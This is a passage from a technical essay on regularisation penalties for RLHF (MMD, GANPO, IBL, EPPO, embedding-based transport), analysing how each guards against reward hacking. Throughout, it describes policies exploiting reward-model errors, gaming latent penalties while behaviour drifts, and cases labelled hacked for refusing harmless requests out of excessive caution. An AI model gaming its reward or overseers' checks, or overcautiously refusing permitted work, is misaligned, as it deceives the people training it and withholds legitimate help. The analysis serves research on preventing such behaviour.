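Squaring also makes the penalty for small shifts very small. If the policy moves a thousandth of its probability to the string, the squared MMD is 0.000002, compared with 0.001 for transport and 0.013 for KL. The squared MMD would therefore barely penalise an exploit that appears in one answer out of a thousand. The unsquared MMD is proportional to the amount moved, but its gradient is undefined at the reference.

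### MMD between whole responses

MMD needs only samples and a similarity score, so a trainer can also apply it to whole responses, using a kernel on text embeddings. If the reference policy gives "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained policy reverses them, the squared MMD is 0.064 when the two responses have a similarity of 0.95. If the second response were "rocks and sand", with a similarity of 0 to the first, the squared MMD would be 1.28. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats in both cases.

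The penalty on a response is then 2β times the amount by which its average similarity to the policy's other responses exceeds its average similarity to the reference's responses. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the corresponding estimate of the squared MMD, which is unbiased because it leaves out comparisons of a sample with itself. The trainer has to generate text from the reference as well as the policy, whereas for KL the reference only scores existing text. The penalty is also a single number for the whole response, so it doesn't show which tokens caused it.

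### Evidence from offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and can't try new ones, has used MMD penalties since 2019. The agent's estimates of how well an action will turn out are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the log. An unconstrained policy favours actions whose value is overestimated, much as a language model exploits errors in a reward model.

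Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, proposed BEAR, which limits the MMD between the policy's actions and the logged ones. They wanted the policy to choose freely among logged actions without having to match how often each one occurs. In their simulations, MMD estimated from few samples roughly allowed this, and four samples worked better than ten. Replacing MMD with KL gave worse results on logs of medium quality, even after they tuned KL by hand.

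Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), one of whom, Tucker, had also co-written the BEAR paper, disputed this in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their framework, BRAC, let them change one design choice at a time. They trained four simulated robots on five logs each and compared MMD, two ways of estimating KL, and a Wasserstein distance. For every variant and robot, they searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths. No divergence was consistently better or worse than the others.

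Wu and colleagues concluded that proper tuning was perhaps the most important difference between methods. KL looked worse when they ran it with settings tuned for MMD. They also found that BEAR's policy almost never stayed within its MMD limit, so the penalty weight kept rising and the limit became, in effect, a strong penalty.

BRAC's result is less informative about tokens than it looks, because KL already reflects how far apart the robots' actions are, which it can't do for entries in a vocabulary. The actions are continuous, and each policy is a bell curve passed through a squashing function. KL between two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Wu and colleagues also expected that the choice of divergence might matter more in contextual bandits, which involve a single choice per situation. RLHF is a contextual bandit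 if one treats a whole response as the choice.

Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, raise a different objection to MMD and therefore prefer KL. If the logged actions form two separate clusters, MMD can give a low penalty to a policy whose actions fall between them, where the log contains none.

The same problem can arise with words. In this example, "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot" are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the reference answers "cold" and "hot" half the time each and never "lukewarm". The table gives the penalty for a policy that always gives the same answer. Both kernels have a width of 2.

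| Measure | Always "hot" | Always "lukewarm" |
|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Squared MMD, Laplacian kernel | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.69 | Infinite |

With the Gaussian kernel, the answer that the reference never gives has the lower penalty. The Laplacian kernel falls off more sharply near zero and avoids the problem here. Zhang and colleagues say their own example uses a Laplacian kernel, but that kernel shouldn't favour the gap there either. The objection seems sound for wide, smooth kernels and weaker for others.

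### DPO-Kernels

Kernels have also entered preference training for language models, but for another purpose. Das, Trivedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware, Kernel-Enhanced, and Divergence-Rich Paradigm for Direct Preference Optimization*, present a method called DPO-Kernels, which maximises the average of

κ[ log( π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ) + γ · log( s(y⁺) / s(y⁻) ) ] − α · D(π, π_ref)

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and s is the similarity between the embeddings of a response and its prompt. The embeddings come from a separate model, jina-embeddings-v3. The function κ is one of four kernels or a mixture of them, and D is one of seven divergences, including KL and the Wasserstein distance. (The original DPO loss has no separate penalty term, since the reference appears inside the preference term.)

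DPO-Kernels changes both parts of the objective, but the kernels and embeddings appear only in the preference term, so they don't measure how far the policy has moved from the reference. The penalty changes only through the choice of the divergence D. MMD isn't one of the seven options, and of those, only the Wasserstein distance can use distances between outcomes.

As printed, the preference term without a kernel simply adds s(y⁺) and s(y⁻) to the objective. If the embedding model is frozen, these are fixed numbers for each training pair, so adding them doesn't change the gradient and can't influence training. Yet Das and colleagues report that the embedding term improves on DPO even without a kernel, which the printed formulas would not explain.

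The printed formula for the radial basis function (RBF) kernel is also doubtful. It is exp(−z²/2σ²), where z is the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. This is largest at z = 0, when the two probabilities are equal. With σ = 1, a policy that favours the preferred response ten to one scores 0.07, and an indifferent policy scores 1, so maximising the kernel would remove the preference. Since the paper reports that RBF was the best single kernel, the code presumably computes something different.

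Das and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 on 12 preference datasets and tested it on factuality, reasoning, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. The mixture of kernels did best overall, but took three to four times as much computation as DPO. With the RBF kernel, the best divergences overall were Rényi and Bhattacharyya, neither of which accounts for similarity between different responses. The Wasserstein distance did well on a measure of overfitting calculated from the model's weights, not from its answers. So the experiments provide little support for a penalty that accounts for similarity of meaning.

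### Grouping responses by meaning

A kernel can also assign a similarity of 1 to two texts in the same class and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then the sum over classes of (p(c) − q(c))², where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of class c. With "cat" and "kitten" in one class, it is 0 for policy A and 1.28 for policy B. A trainer who has such classes can equally well use KL over classes, which is the between-class part of the ordinary KL penalty. KL over classes keeps the heavy penalty on rare classes, which MMD lacks.

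Semantic entropy gives a way to group answers into classes by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023 to detect uncertainty in a model's answer rather than its wording. They sample several answers to a question, then use a language model trained to recognise entailment to compare each pair. Two answers belong to the same class if each entails the other. The entropy over the classes is low when the answers share a meaning, even if their wording differs.

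A reference penalty could use the same grouping:

1. Sample responses to a prompt from both the policy and the reference.
2. Sort all of them into classes by mutual entailment.
3. Estimate p(c) and q(c) from the share of each model's responses in each class.
4. Deduct β · log [ p(c) / q(c) ] from the reward of every policy response in class c.

With accurate shares, this deduction gives the right gradient for KL over classes, for the same reason that log u does for ordinary KL.

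Estimating the shares accurately takes a lot of computation. Ten responses from each model form 190 pairs, which require up to 380 entailment checks for one prompt. For the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, that would be almost 12 million checks, though comparing each new response with only one member of each class would avoid many of them. Ten samples are also too few to estimate the shares of rare meanings. If the reference expresses a meaning 1% of the time, ten samples miss it 90% of the time, and the estimated penalty for it is then infinite.

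The trainer can avoid sampling from the reference by using the identity

q(c) / p(c) = average of 1/u over the policy's responses in class c

where u is again the probability ratio. The penalty is β times minus the logarithm of this average. Ordinary KL takes the logarithm of each ratio and then averages, so the two penalties differ only in the order of these steps.

For policy A, the identity gives the right answer only if the sample includes "cat", whose 1/u is 17. Only one in eighteen of the policy's responses in that class is "cat", so more than half of all batches of ten such responses contain only "kitten". For those batches, the trainer would deduct β · ln 17, as ordinary KL does for "kitten". Long responses would make this worse, since their ratios vary far more.

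### Wording and grouping errors

A penalty on classes alone does not constrain the choice of wording within a class. The best policy therefore puts all of a class's probability on the wording with the highest reward, even if the advantage is slight and the text is strange. For example, "Paris" and "Paris Paris Paris" arguably entail each other, so if the reward model overrates repetition, the policy could shift to the second answer without the penalty that ordinary KL would impose.

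A trainer could instead keep both parts of KL and weight them differently, say 0.1 between classes and 0.02 within them. The penalty would then be 0.045 for policy A and 0.220 for policy B, against 0.227 for both under ordinary KL with β = 0.1. The optimum still has an exact form, in which the reward tilts the reference exponentially within each class with β = 0.02 and then tilts the classes with β = 0.1. Adopting a meaningless string would still incur a large penalty, because even the smaller weight multiplies a logarithm that grows without limit as the string's reference probability shrinks. The trainer would have to tune two coefficients, though, and would still need the classes.

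Mutual entailment can also put similar answers in different classes. "It's a kitten" entails "it's a cat", but not the other way round, so the method would separate the two answers and give policy A the full penalty. Longer responses almost always differ in some detail. For example, two 500-word answers that give the same advice with different examples don't entail each other. If every response ends up in its own class, the penalty becomes ordinary KL again.

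Putting different meanings in the same class is more dangerous than splitting one meaning across several. If the entailment model misses a "not" and groups "this is safe to eat" with its negation, the policy can switch between them with no between-class penalty. Training would tend to produce such switches wherever the reward favours them. The penalty is supposed to guard against errors in the reward model, but it would then rely on a second learned model that the trainer must also protect against exploitation.

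## Penalties on internal representations instead of token probabilities

A penalty on classes of meaning needs a second model to decide which responses belong together. Every language model already turns text into vectors, called latent representations or hidden states, before it computes any probabilities, so a trainer could compare those vectors instead. GANPO, published in 2026, penalises a policy for representing a given text differently from the reference. IBL, published a few months earlier, represents the policy's own responses as vectors and penalises those that lie far from the reference's responses.

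### Hidden states and next-token probabilities

Each layer of a language model computes a vector at every position of a text. The model scores each possible next token by comparing the final layer's vector, the hidden state h, with that token's output embedding. Two models with the same output embeddings and the same h after a prefix give the same next-token probabilities.

The closer two tokens' output embeddings are, the further the hidden state h must move to change the odds between them by a given amount. Reversing odds of 17:1 changes the log-odds by ln 289, or 5.67. If the embeddings of "cat" and "kitten" are 0.2 apart, h has to move at least 28 units to reverse those odds. If the embeddings of "cat" and "table" are 1.0 apart, 5.7 units can be enough. A plain distance between hidden states at a single prefix could therefore penalise a switch from "cat" to its near-synonym "kitten" more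 heavily than a switch from "cat" to "table".

The argument for latent penalties concerns the vectors a model computes for texts it has read. Jiang and colleagues, who developed GANPO, measure distances from "Hi there" in latent space. They find that paraphrases lie close to it even though most of their tokens differ, while phrases that share more tokens but differ in meaning lie further away.

KL is hard to compute between two models' hidden states because it requires the probability of each outcome under both models, and a language model computes probabilities for tokens but not for its hidden states. Estimating these probabilities by counting how often each vector occurs doesn't work, because the two models almost never produce exactly the same vector, which makes the estimated KL infinite.

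### A discriminator instead of a density

GANPO gets round this with a discriminator, a small network trained to tell the two models' vectors apart. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a network that learns to spot its fakes. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in the form with an upper limit of log 4, the link is exact:

JS = log 4 + maximum over D of [ average of log D(h_ref) + average of log(1 − D(h_π)) ]

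Here h_ref and h_π are vectors from the reference and the policy, and D(h) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that h came from the reference. If the vectors are indistinguishable, the best D is 0.5 everywhere and the divergence is zero.

Standard GANs are unstable to train, so Jiang and colleagues use a relativistic version. The discriminator gives each vector a score C(h), and the probability depends on how that score compares with the other model's average:

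- For a reference vector, D(h) = σ( C(h) − average score of the policy's vectors ).
- For a policy vector, D(h) = σ( C(h) − average score of the reference's vectors ).

Suppose every reference vector scores 1 and every policy vector scores −1. The discriminator then gives reference vectors a probability of 0.88 and policy vectors 0.12. Putting these into the formula gives 1.13, not far below the limit of 1.39.

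The paper proves that the relativistic version is a true divergence if the maximum runs over all possible scoring functions. In practice, this would make it useless as a measure of similarity, because an unrestricted function could separate two vectors that differ only in the tenth decimal place, and the divergence would be at its maximum however close the models were. Distance matters only because the discriminator is limited. It compresses each hidden state to 512 numbers, passes them through a small transformer, averages over the positions and produces a single score. Some of its layers also limit how steeply their output can change. These limits make GANPO sensitive to similarity, much as the cost matrix does for transport, but nobody has chosen them to match human judgements of meaning.

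### The term added to DPO

GANPO needs no newly generated text. It works with a dataset of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and both models read both responses. This gives four sets of hidden states, which Jiang and colleagues use to train two discriminators:

1. The positive discriminator learns to score the reference's vectors for chosen responses above the policy's, and the policy's above the reference's vectors for rejected responses.
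2. The negative discriminator learns to score the reference's vectors for rejected responses above the policy's, and the policy's above the reference's vectors for chosen responses.

The policy then minimises

preference loss + λ · [ average of log(1 − D₊(h_π⁺)) + average of log(1 − D₋(h_π⁻)) ]

where λ is 1, the plus signs refer to chosen responses and the minus signs to rejected ones. The preference loss can come from DPO or from SimPO, a variant that dispenses with the reference model. The discriminators and the policy take turns to update.

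The second comparison in each discriminator's training makes the added term partly a second preference signal. When the policy still equals the reference, the positive discriminator can't separate the two models, but it can learn to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The policy then lowers its loss by making its vectors for chosen responses less like those for rejected responses, which moves it away from the reference. The negative discriminator likewise leads the policy to make its vectors for rejected responses less like those for chosen ones. This fits another result in the paper, that GANPO had larger margins between chosen and rejected responses than DPO or SimPO throughout training. A term that only held the policy near the reference should have made the margins smaller.

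The restraint also weakens as the policy drifts, because the gradient of log(1 − D) with respect to a policy vector's score has size D. This is 0.5 when the discriminator can't distinguish the models, 0.12 in the example above, and 0.02 if the average scores are four apart.

### GANPO's results

Jiang and colleagues trained two small chat models for one pass over UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The table gives win rates corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

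| Method | Gemma2-2B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.79 | 32.34 |
| DPO with GANPO | 29.69 | 33.87 |
| SimPO | 36.03 | 48.31 |
| SimPO with GANPO | 36.74 | 50.48 |

GANPO is ahead in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.2 points, with answers of about the same length. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and the training runs weren't repeated. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, though it is less likely that all four are. On tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, GANPO and DPO are within 0.4 points of each other.

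GANPO's score on Gemma2-2B depended on the type of discriminator. It was 29.69 with the transformer, 27.52 with a simple feed-forward network and 27.03 with a fixed squared-error measure. The last two scores are slightly below that of DPO alone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the discriminator has to process the whole sequence. But the squared-error version, which most plainly penalises distance from the reference, brought no gain. They didn't test the transformer without its second comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the extra preference signal.

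GANPO also performed better than DPO when sampling was more random. A language model's temperature sets how random its choice of tokens is, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Jiang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1.5 on Gemma2-2B and used a separate reward model to judge the answers. GANPO beat DPO over a wide range of temperatures, and its lead grew at 1.0 and above. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20% between temperatures of 0 and 1, while GANPO's fell less.

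They attribute this to a sturdier internal structure. A simpler explanation is that GANPO's probabilities are more concentrated, so raising the temperature by the same amount adds less randomness. Comparing the two models at equal entropy instead of equal temperature would distinguish between these explanations.

With DPO, training took 4% longer for Gemma and 5% longer for Llama. With SimPO, it took 50% and 34% longer, partly because SimPO does not otherwise run a reference model.

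### Paraphrases and GANPO's training data

GANPO's mechanism doesn't fit its motivation well. The paper objects to token-level penalties because of how they treat paraphrases. To solve this problem, a penalty would have to stay small when the policy replaces one of the reference model's phrases with another that means the same. GANPO instead gives both models the same responses from the dataset, rather than text the policy generates, and the penalty depends on how much their representations differ. The discriminators never compare a response with its paraphrase, so the similarity between paraphrases' vectors doesn't directly affect the penalty.

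Rewording can still affect the penalty indirectly. If the policy starts to assign "kitten" a higher probability than "cat", its hidden state changes at prefixes in the dataset where either word could come next. But switching between near-synonyms can require a larger change in the hidden state than switching between unrelated words, as the calculation above showed.

The discriminators also compare whole collections of vectors, not the two models' vectors for each text. If a dataset contains "this is safe to eat" and "this is not safe to eat" equally often, and the policy swaps the vectors it gives to the two sentences, the collection is unchanged, so no discriminator could detect the swap. DPO's own loss would discourage such a change, since it compares the two models' probabilities for each response.

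That loss also makes the results harder to interpret. GANPO keeps DPO's implicit KL penalty, so the DPO experiments compare KL alone with KL plus a latent term. In the SimPO experiments, GANPO's term is the only link to the reference, but the baseline has no reference penalty. Neither set of experiments shows whether a latent penalty works better than KL. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of regularisation may complement each other and need more study.

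### A reward model with a bottleneck

IBL does compare the responses that the policy generates. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) first change the reward model. An ordinary reward model can rely on features that happen to accompany good answers in its training data, such as length. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and response through an information bottleneck of 128 or 256 numbers before it predicts the reward.

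An encoder reads the text and outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of these numbers. The model draws the numbers at random from the corresponding normal distributions, and a small decoder turns them into a reward. Training maximises the log-probability of the human preference minus a small multiple (0.1 worked best) of

Σ ½ · ( m² + s² − 1 − log s² )

This is the KL divergence between the encoder's normal distributions and standard ones, which can be calculated with a formula because both densities are known. A number with m = 0 and s = 1 for every text carries no information and adds nothing to the sum. A number that separates texts into two groups, with m = 2 for one group, m = −2 for the other and s = 0.5 for both, adds 2.3 for each text, or 0.23 after the multiplication. Training keeps such a distinction only if it improves the prediction of preferences by more than 0.23.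 Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, which suggests that the bottleneck removed some of the bias towards length.

### The IBL penalty

Before reinforcement learning starts, Miao and colleagues encode a set of responses from the supervised fine-tuned model and compute their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix records how much the vectors vary in each direction. During training, the encoder turns each response from the policy into a vector s, and the trainer deducts γ times its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

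distance = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Suppose the reference's responses vary in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Measured in standard deviations, a response one unit from the average is at distance 1 if it differs in the first direction and 10 if it differs in the second.

Two paraphrases with the same vector get the same penalty, however different their tokens and prefixes are. "Cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats" would probably have the same vector. But the encoder learns to keep whatever predicts human preferences, which isn't the same as meaning, so two opposite opinions that raters like equally could also end up with the same vector.

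The reference policy doesn't minimise this distance, so the distance isn't a divergence. If the reference's vectors follow a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, a typical reference response is about √128, or 11, from the average. With γ at 0.1, the trainer deducts about 1.1 from the reward of that response and nothing from the reward of one exactly at the average. The method also uses the same average for all prompts, so a response typical of another prompt might get a low penalty even if the reference would never give it to the current prompt.

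IBL is closely related to KL. If the policy's vectors keep the reference's covariance and only their average moves, by a Mahalanobis distance of D, the KL divergence between the two distributions of vectors is D²/2. By the data processing inequality, this is at most the KL over texts. IBL penalises D instead of its square, which changes the best policy. Suppose the reward is a linear function of s and has standard deviation ρ over the reference's responses. Moving a distance D from the average in the best direction then adds ρ · D to the reward and γ · D to the penalty. If γ is below ρ, moving further always increases the reward more than the penalty, and if γ is above ρ, the best response is the average one. With a penalty of β · D²/2, the best distance would be D = ρ/β. InfoRM's decoder isn't linear and many vectors correspond to no actual text, so the change at γ = ρ won't be so abrupt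 in real training.

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty as a form of pessimism. They assume that the reward is θᵀs, that the encoder is fixed, and that the data determine the weights θ only to within an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward consistent with the data is

θ̂ᵀs − √B · √( sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s )

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid. Measuring from μ instead of zero then gives the IBL penalty. The trainer is therefore cautious about responses whose features were rare in the data, where the chi-squared penalty is cautious about responses that were themselves rare. The proof also treats the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from the fine-tuned model. It covers errors in how the reward model weighs its features, but not errors in the features.

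### Hacked responses as outliers

The evidence for IBL is that responses that exploit the reward model have unusual vectors. Miao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 label a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across 15 datasets, the hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the others. Euclidean and cosine distance separated the two groups poorly. In a standard reward model's latent space, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

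This is good evidence that crude exploits are outliers. A fluent answer with a false claim would meet none of the three criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether such answers are outliers too.

For the main results, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and could declare a tie. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won and lost against InfoRM with a KL penalty and against InfoRM with no penalty. The prompts come from the helpful and harmless halves of Anthropic's dataset.

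| Model | Helpful: vs KL | Helpful: vs no penalty | Harmless: vs KL | Harmless: vs no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0–13.0 | 28.2–24.2 | 30.0–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7–15.9 | 31.5–19.4 | 33.3–27.2 | 42.0–20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2–17.0 | 31.5–28.1 | 31.6–27.5 | 34.8–19.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4–16.8 | 25.8–20.8 | 32.0–26.0 | 43.6–17.9 |

IBL won more often than it lost in every comparison. On helpful prompts it beat KL easily but was only a little better than no penalty, which implies the KL penalty made these answers considerably worse. On harmless prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking, both penalties helped and IBL's lead over KL was small.

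Miao and colleagues tried KL coefficients as low as 0.0001, at which the penalty should hardly restrain the policy. If KL did so much worse than no penalty on helpful prompts, they presumably chose a larger coefficient, perhaps because harmless prompts needed one. Each policy used the same coefficient for both kinds of prompt. IBL had the advantage of preventing hacking on one kind without holding the policy back on the other. A KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each kind might get some of the same benefit, but the experiments don't include one.

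The same distances can also help decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues run a significance test on each response's distance and track the share of outliers during training. On Llama2-7B with a standard reward model, stopping when this share rose gave better answers than training with a KL penalty. IBL also takes little compute, because the reward model already encodes every response and the reference's average and covariance are computed before training. No reference model has to run alongside the policy.

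### Energy loss and other internal signals

An earlier method by several of the same researchers reduces the internal comparison to one number per response. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its components. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus that of its output, averaged over the tokens of a response. In the final layer, this loss grew during reinforcement learning, most of all for responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. The paper's method, EPPO, subtracts from the reward a multiple of the absolute difference between the policy's energy loss and the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt.

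EPPO won more comparisons than it lost against PPO with a KL penalty in all 16 pairings of four models and four test sets. The results ranged from 59% wins and 11% losses for Llama3-8B on helpful prompts to 36% wins and 34% losses for Mistral-7B on harmless prompts.

Energy can't measure similarity of meaning. The vectors (3, −1) and (1, 3) both have an energy of 4 but point in very different directions, so responses with nothing in common can have the same energy loss. EPPO's gains must come from something else, and its developers suggest that it works like an entropy bonus.

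Their theoretical explanation is weaker than it looks. They prove that the mutual information between prompt and response, a measure of how much the response depends on the prompt, is at most

average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

where ΔE is the energy loss, σ is a positive constant and α is the average energy of the layer's output minus that of its input. By this definition, α is minus the average of ΔE, so the first term is the variance of the energy loss divided by 2σ². Raising the energy loss by the same amount for every prompt leaves the bound unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a general rise in energy loss should make answers less relevant. The paper itself says that the effect is an open question once the energy loss exceeds −α, which is to say, above its own average. The measured association with hacking doesn't depend on the theorem.

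Other methods use internal features to decide what to penalise. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces the KL term of earlier preference methods with a constraint on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features. This is partly to avoid the computation that the KL term adds. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward that a trained model seems to optimise and separates the part linked to hacking. It then either trains the model on the rest of the reward or subtracts the hacking part as a penalty, with a KL term to keep the corrected model close to the original.

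A method can also outperform a KL penalty without comparing texts or representations. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalises the size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions where the reward model tends to be more accurate. In its experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty with human-preference rewards, with rule-based rewards for mathematics, and with a language model as the judge. Outperforming KL is therefore only weak evidence that a penalty works because it accounts for meaning.

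### Lowering the penalty while behaviour changes

A policy can reduce a latent penalty without keeping its behaviour close to the reference's. How it could do so depends on which network computes the vectors.

With IBL, the vectors come from a frozen reward model, so the policy can influence them only through the text it writes. The encoder maps each response to 128 or 256 numbers, and the reward and the penalty both depend only on those numbers. If a sound answer and a subtly wrong one map to the same numbers, they get the same reward and the same penalty. KL would at least penalise the wrong answer if it were improbable under the reference. When IBL replaces KL, fluency and style are also constrained only through the encoder's output, and the encoder's training favours discarding anything that didn't affect the raters' choices.

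The evidence on outliers doesn't rule this out. Most of it comes from policies trained without the penalty, so nothing discouraged them from producing unusual vectors. A policy trained with IBL gains from any exploit that the encoder maps to an ordinary vector. Miao and colleagues report that the share of outliers stayed low under IBL, but the penalty itself pushes that share down. Their other checks are more independent of the penalty. GPT-4 identified fewer hacked responses, and win rates held up through the end of training, although training lasted only one pass over the prompts.

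GANPO takes the vectors from the policy itself, and the gradient flows through them, so training can change a vector directly, whether or not the policy's text changes. The policy's output embeddings can also change. In the toy vocabulary of "happy", "glad" and "copper", swapping the output embeddings of "happy" and "copper" would swap their probabilities but leave every final hidden state for a given text the same, so the discriminators' inputs would not change. DPO's implicit KL penalty would reflect the swap on the responses in the dataset, but SimPO has no such penalty. The discriminators are also given only dataset responses, so nothing in GANPO measures how the policy behaves after prefixes that only it would write.

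GANPO's discriminators keep learning as the policy changes, so a way of exploiting them at one step may stop working a few steps later. IBL's encoder lacks this protection. EPPO falls between the two because its vectors come from the policy, but the penalty enters the reward as a fixed number, so training favours texts with a suitable energy loss rather than adjusting the hidden states directly.

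Jiang and colleagues tested how well a discriminator judges unusual text. They sampled answers from Gemma2-2B at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, scored them with the discriminator and with a reward model trained on the same preferences, and compared both sets of scores with those of a stronger reward model. The discriminator's correlations with the stronger model were 0.59 and 0.52, compared with 0.14 and −0.50 for the ordinary reward model. The discriminator was therefore much better at judging text degraded by random sampling. A harder test would use text that a policy has learned to write because it scores well. One could run it by generating more and more answers to each prompt, keeping the one with the best combination of reward and penalty, and checking whether a stronger reward model's score for the selected answers eventually falls.

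## Whether embedding distance measures meaning

Wasserstein Policy Regularization computes its penalty from the distances between token embeddings, assuming that nearby tokens mean nearly the same thing. This assumption holds reasonably well for topic, since "hot" is closer to "warm" than to "invoice". But it fails to distinguish opposites, which matters more to users, because "hot" is also close to "cold".

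### Words that share contexts

A model computes the odds between two tokens from the difference between their output embeddings. If those odds barely change from one prefix to another, separating the embeddings would do little to reduce the training loss, apart from a component for overall frequency. Synonyms often meet this condition, but so do opposites. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the two words appear in the same context. Synonyms can fail the condition if they appear in different kinds of writing, as "moggy" and "cat" do.

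*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes an "antonym paradox", in which opposites often fall into the same cluster because they share a subject, and differ only along one axis within it. Linguists described this problem in the 1980s, and it reappeared in the word vectors of the 2010s. Words with opposite meanings also don't have opposite vectors. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between input embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.12 for T5-large and 0.32 for RoBERTa-large, and the survey found no values near −1.

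In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested three models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B. From WordNet, a lexical database, they took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. Cosine similarity hardly distinguished synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words. The smallest model showed a modest difference at the embedding layer, which disappeared in later layers, and Llama showed a slight difference at its final layer. Their description doesn't make clear whether they compared the two words within each pair or words from different pairs. The second would be a weaker test.

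Diera and Scherp also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden states, to identify the relation between two words that appear in a short sentence. On Llama, it reached an accuracy of 0.98 for antonyms and 0.74 for synonyms at the best layers. So a model can represent that two words are opposites even when the plain distance between their vectors is almost no guide to this.

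### When a reversal is cheap

Suppose a user asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The reference policy answers "no" with probability 0.95 and "yes" with probability 0.05, and the embeddings of the two words are 0.1 apart, half the distance assumed earlier for "cat" and "kitten". If the trained policy swaps these probabilities, the transport cost is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the harmless switch from "cat" to "kitten". The KL divergence is 2.65 nats, higher than for either switch away from "cat" in the earlier example.

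The two penalties have different units, so a fair comparison has to match their strengths. With β at 0.1 for KL, a transport β of 0.284 gives the same penalty for policy B, which outputs "table". Under exact transport, a reward error of just over 0.028 is then enough to move all the probability from "no" to "yes", whereas under KL an error of 0.29 only makes the two answers equally likely.

The KL penalty for switching the reference's answer from "yes" to "no" is low only when the reference is almost evenly split between them. But if the embedding distance between the two words is small, an optimal transport penalty based on that distance is low even when the reference is confident.

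"Safe" and "unsafe" should behave the same way. Digits may be worse, because almost any sentence containing "take 2 tablets" would be equally grammatical with "8". A penalty based on shared contexts would treat the change of dose as a near-paraphrase. Na and colleagues didn't count reversed answers, so how often this happens in training is unknown.

Embedding distance is also the same in both directions, while the relation between words often isn't. If a policy replaces "beagle" with "dog", the sentence loses detail but stays true, whereas replacing "dog" with "beagle" adds a claim that may be false. Optimal transport can penalise the two replacements differently, but not if the penalty is the distance between their embeddings.

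### Fragments, senses and rare tokens

Many tokens are fragments of words. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) points out that a fragment doesn't represent a full linguistic unit, so nobody can say what it should be close to. If a model splits "kitten" into "kit" and "ten", the distance between "kitten" and "kit" should be zero when "kit" is the start of "kitten" and large when it means a first-aid kit. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* removed fragments, special tokens and tokens without frequency data before it looked for clusters of meaning, which left 30,932 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. A penalty on next tokens also needs distances for the tokens that were removed.

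Whole words have a related problem, because each has one embedding for all its senses. "Right" should be close to "correct" after "That's" and far from it after "Turn", but a fixed cost matrix gives the pair the same distance in both contexts.

Rare tokens have unreliable positions in embedding space. A token's input embedding gets a training signal only when the token appears, so one that almost never appears stays near its random starting point. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) lists the nearest neighbours of a common English insult in one embedding layer. The closest is the padding token, which only fills unused space, followed by several word fragments. The list measures distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, so Euclidean distance might give better neighbours. If a meaningless token is close to an ordinary word, a transport-based divergence adds only a small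 penalty when the policy moves probability from the word to that token.

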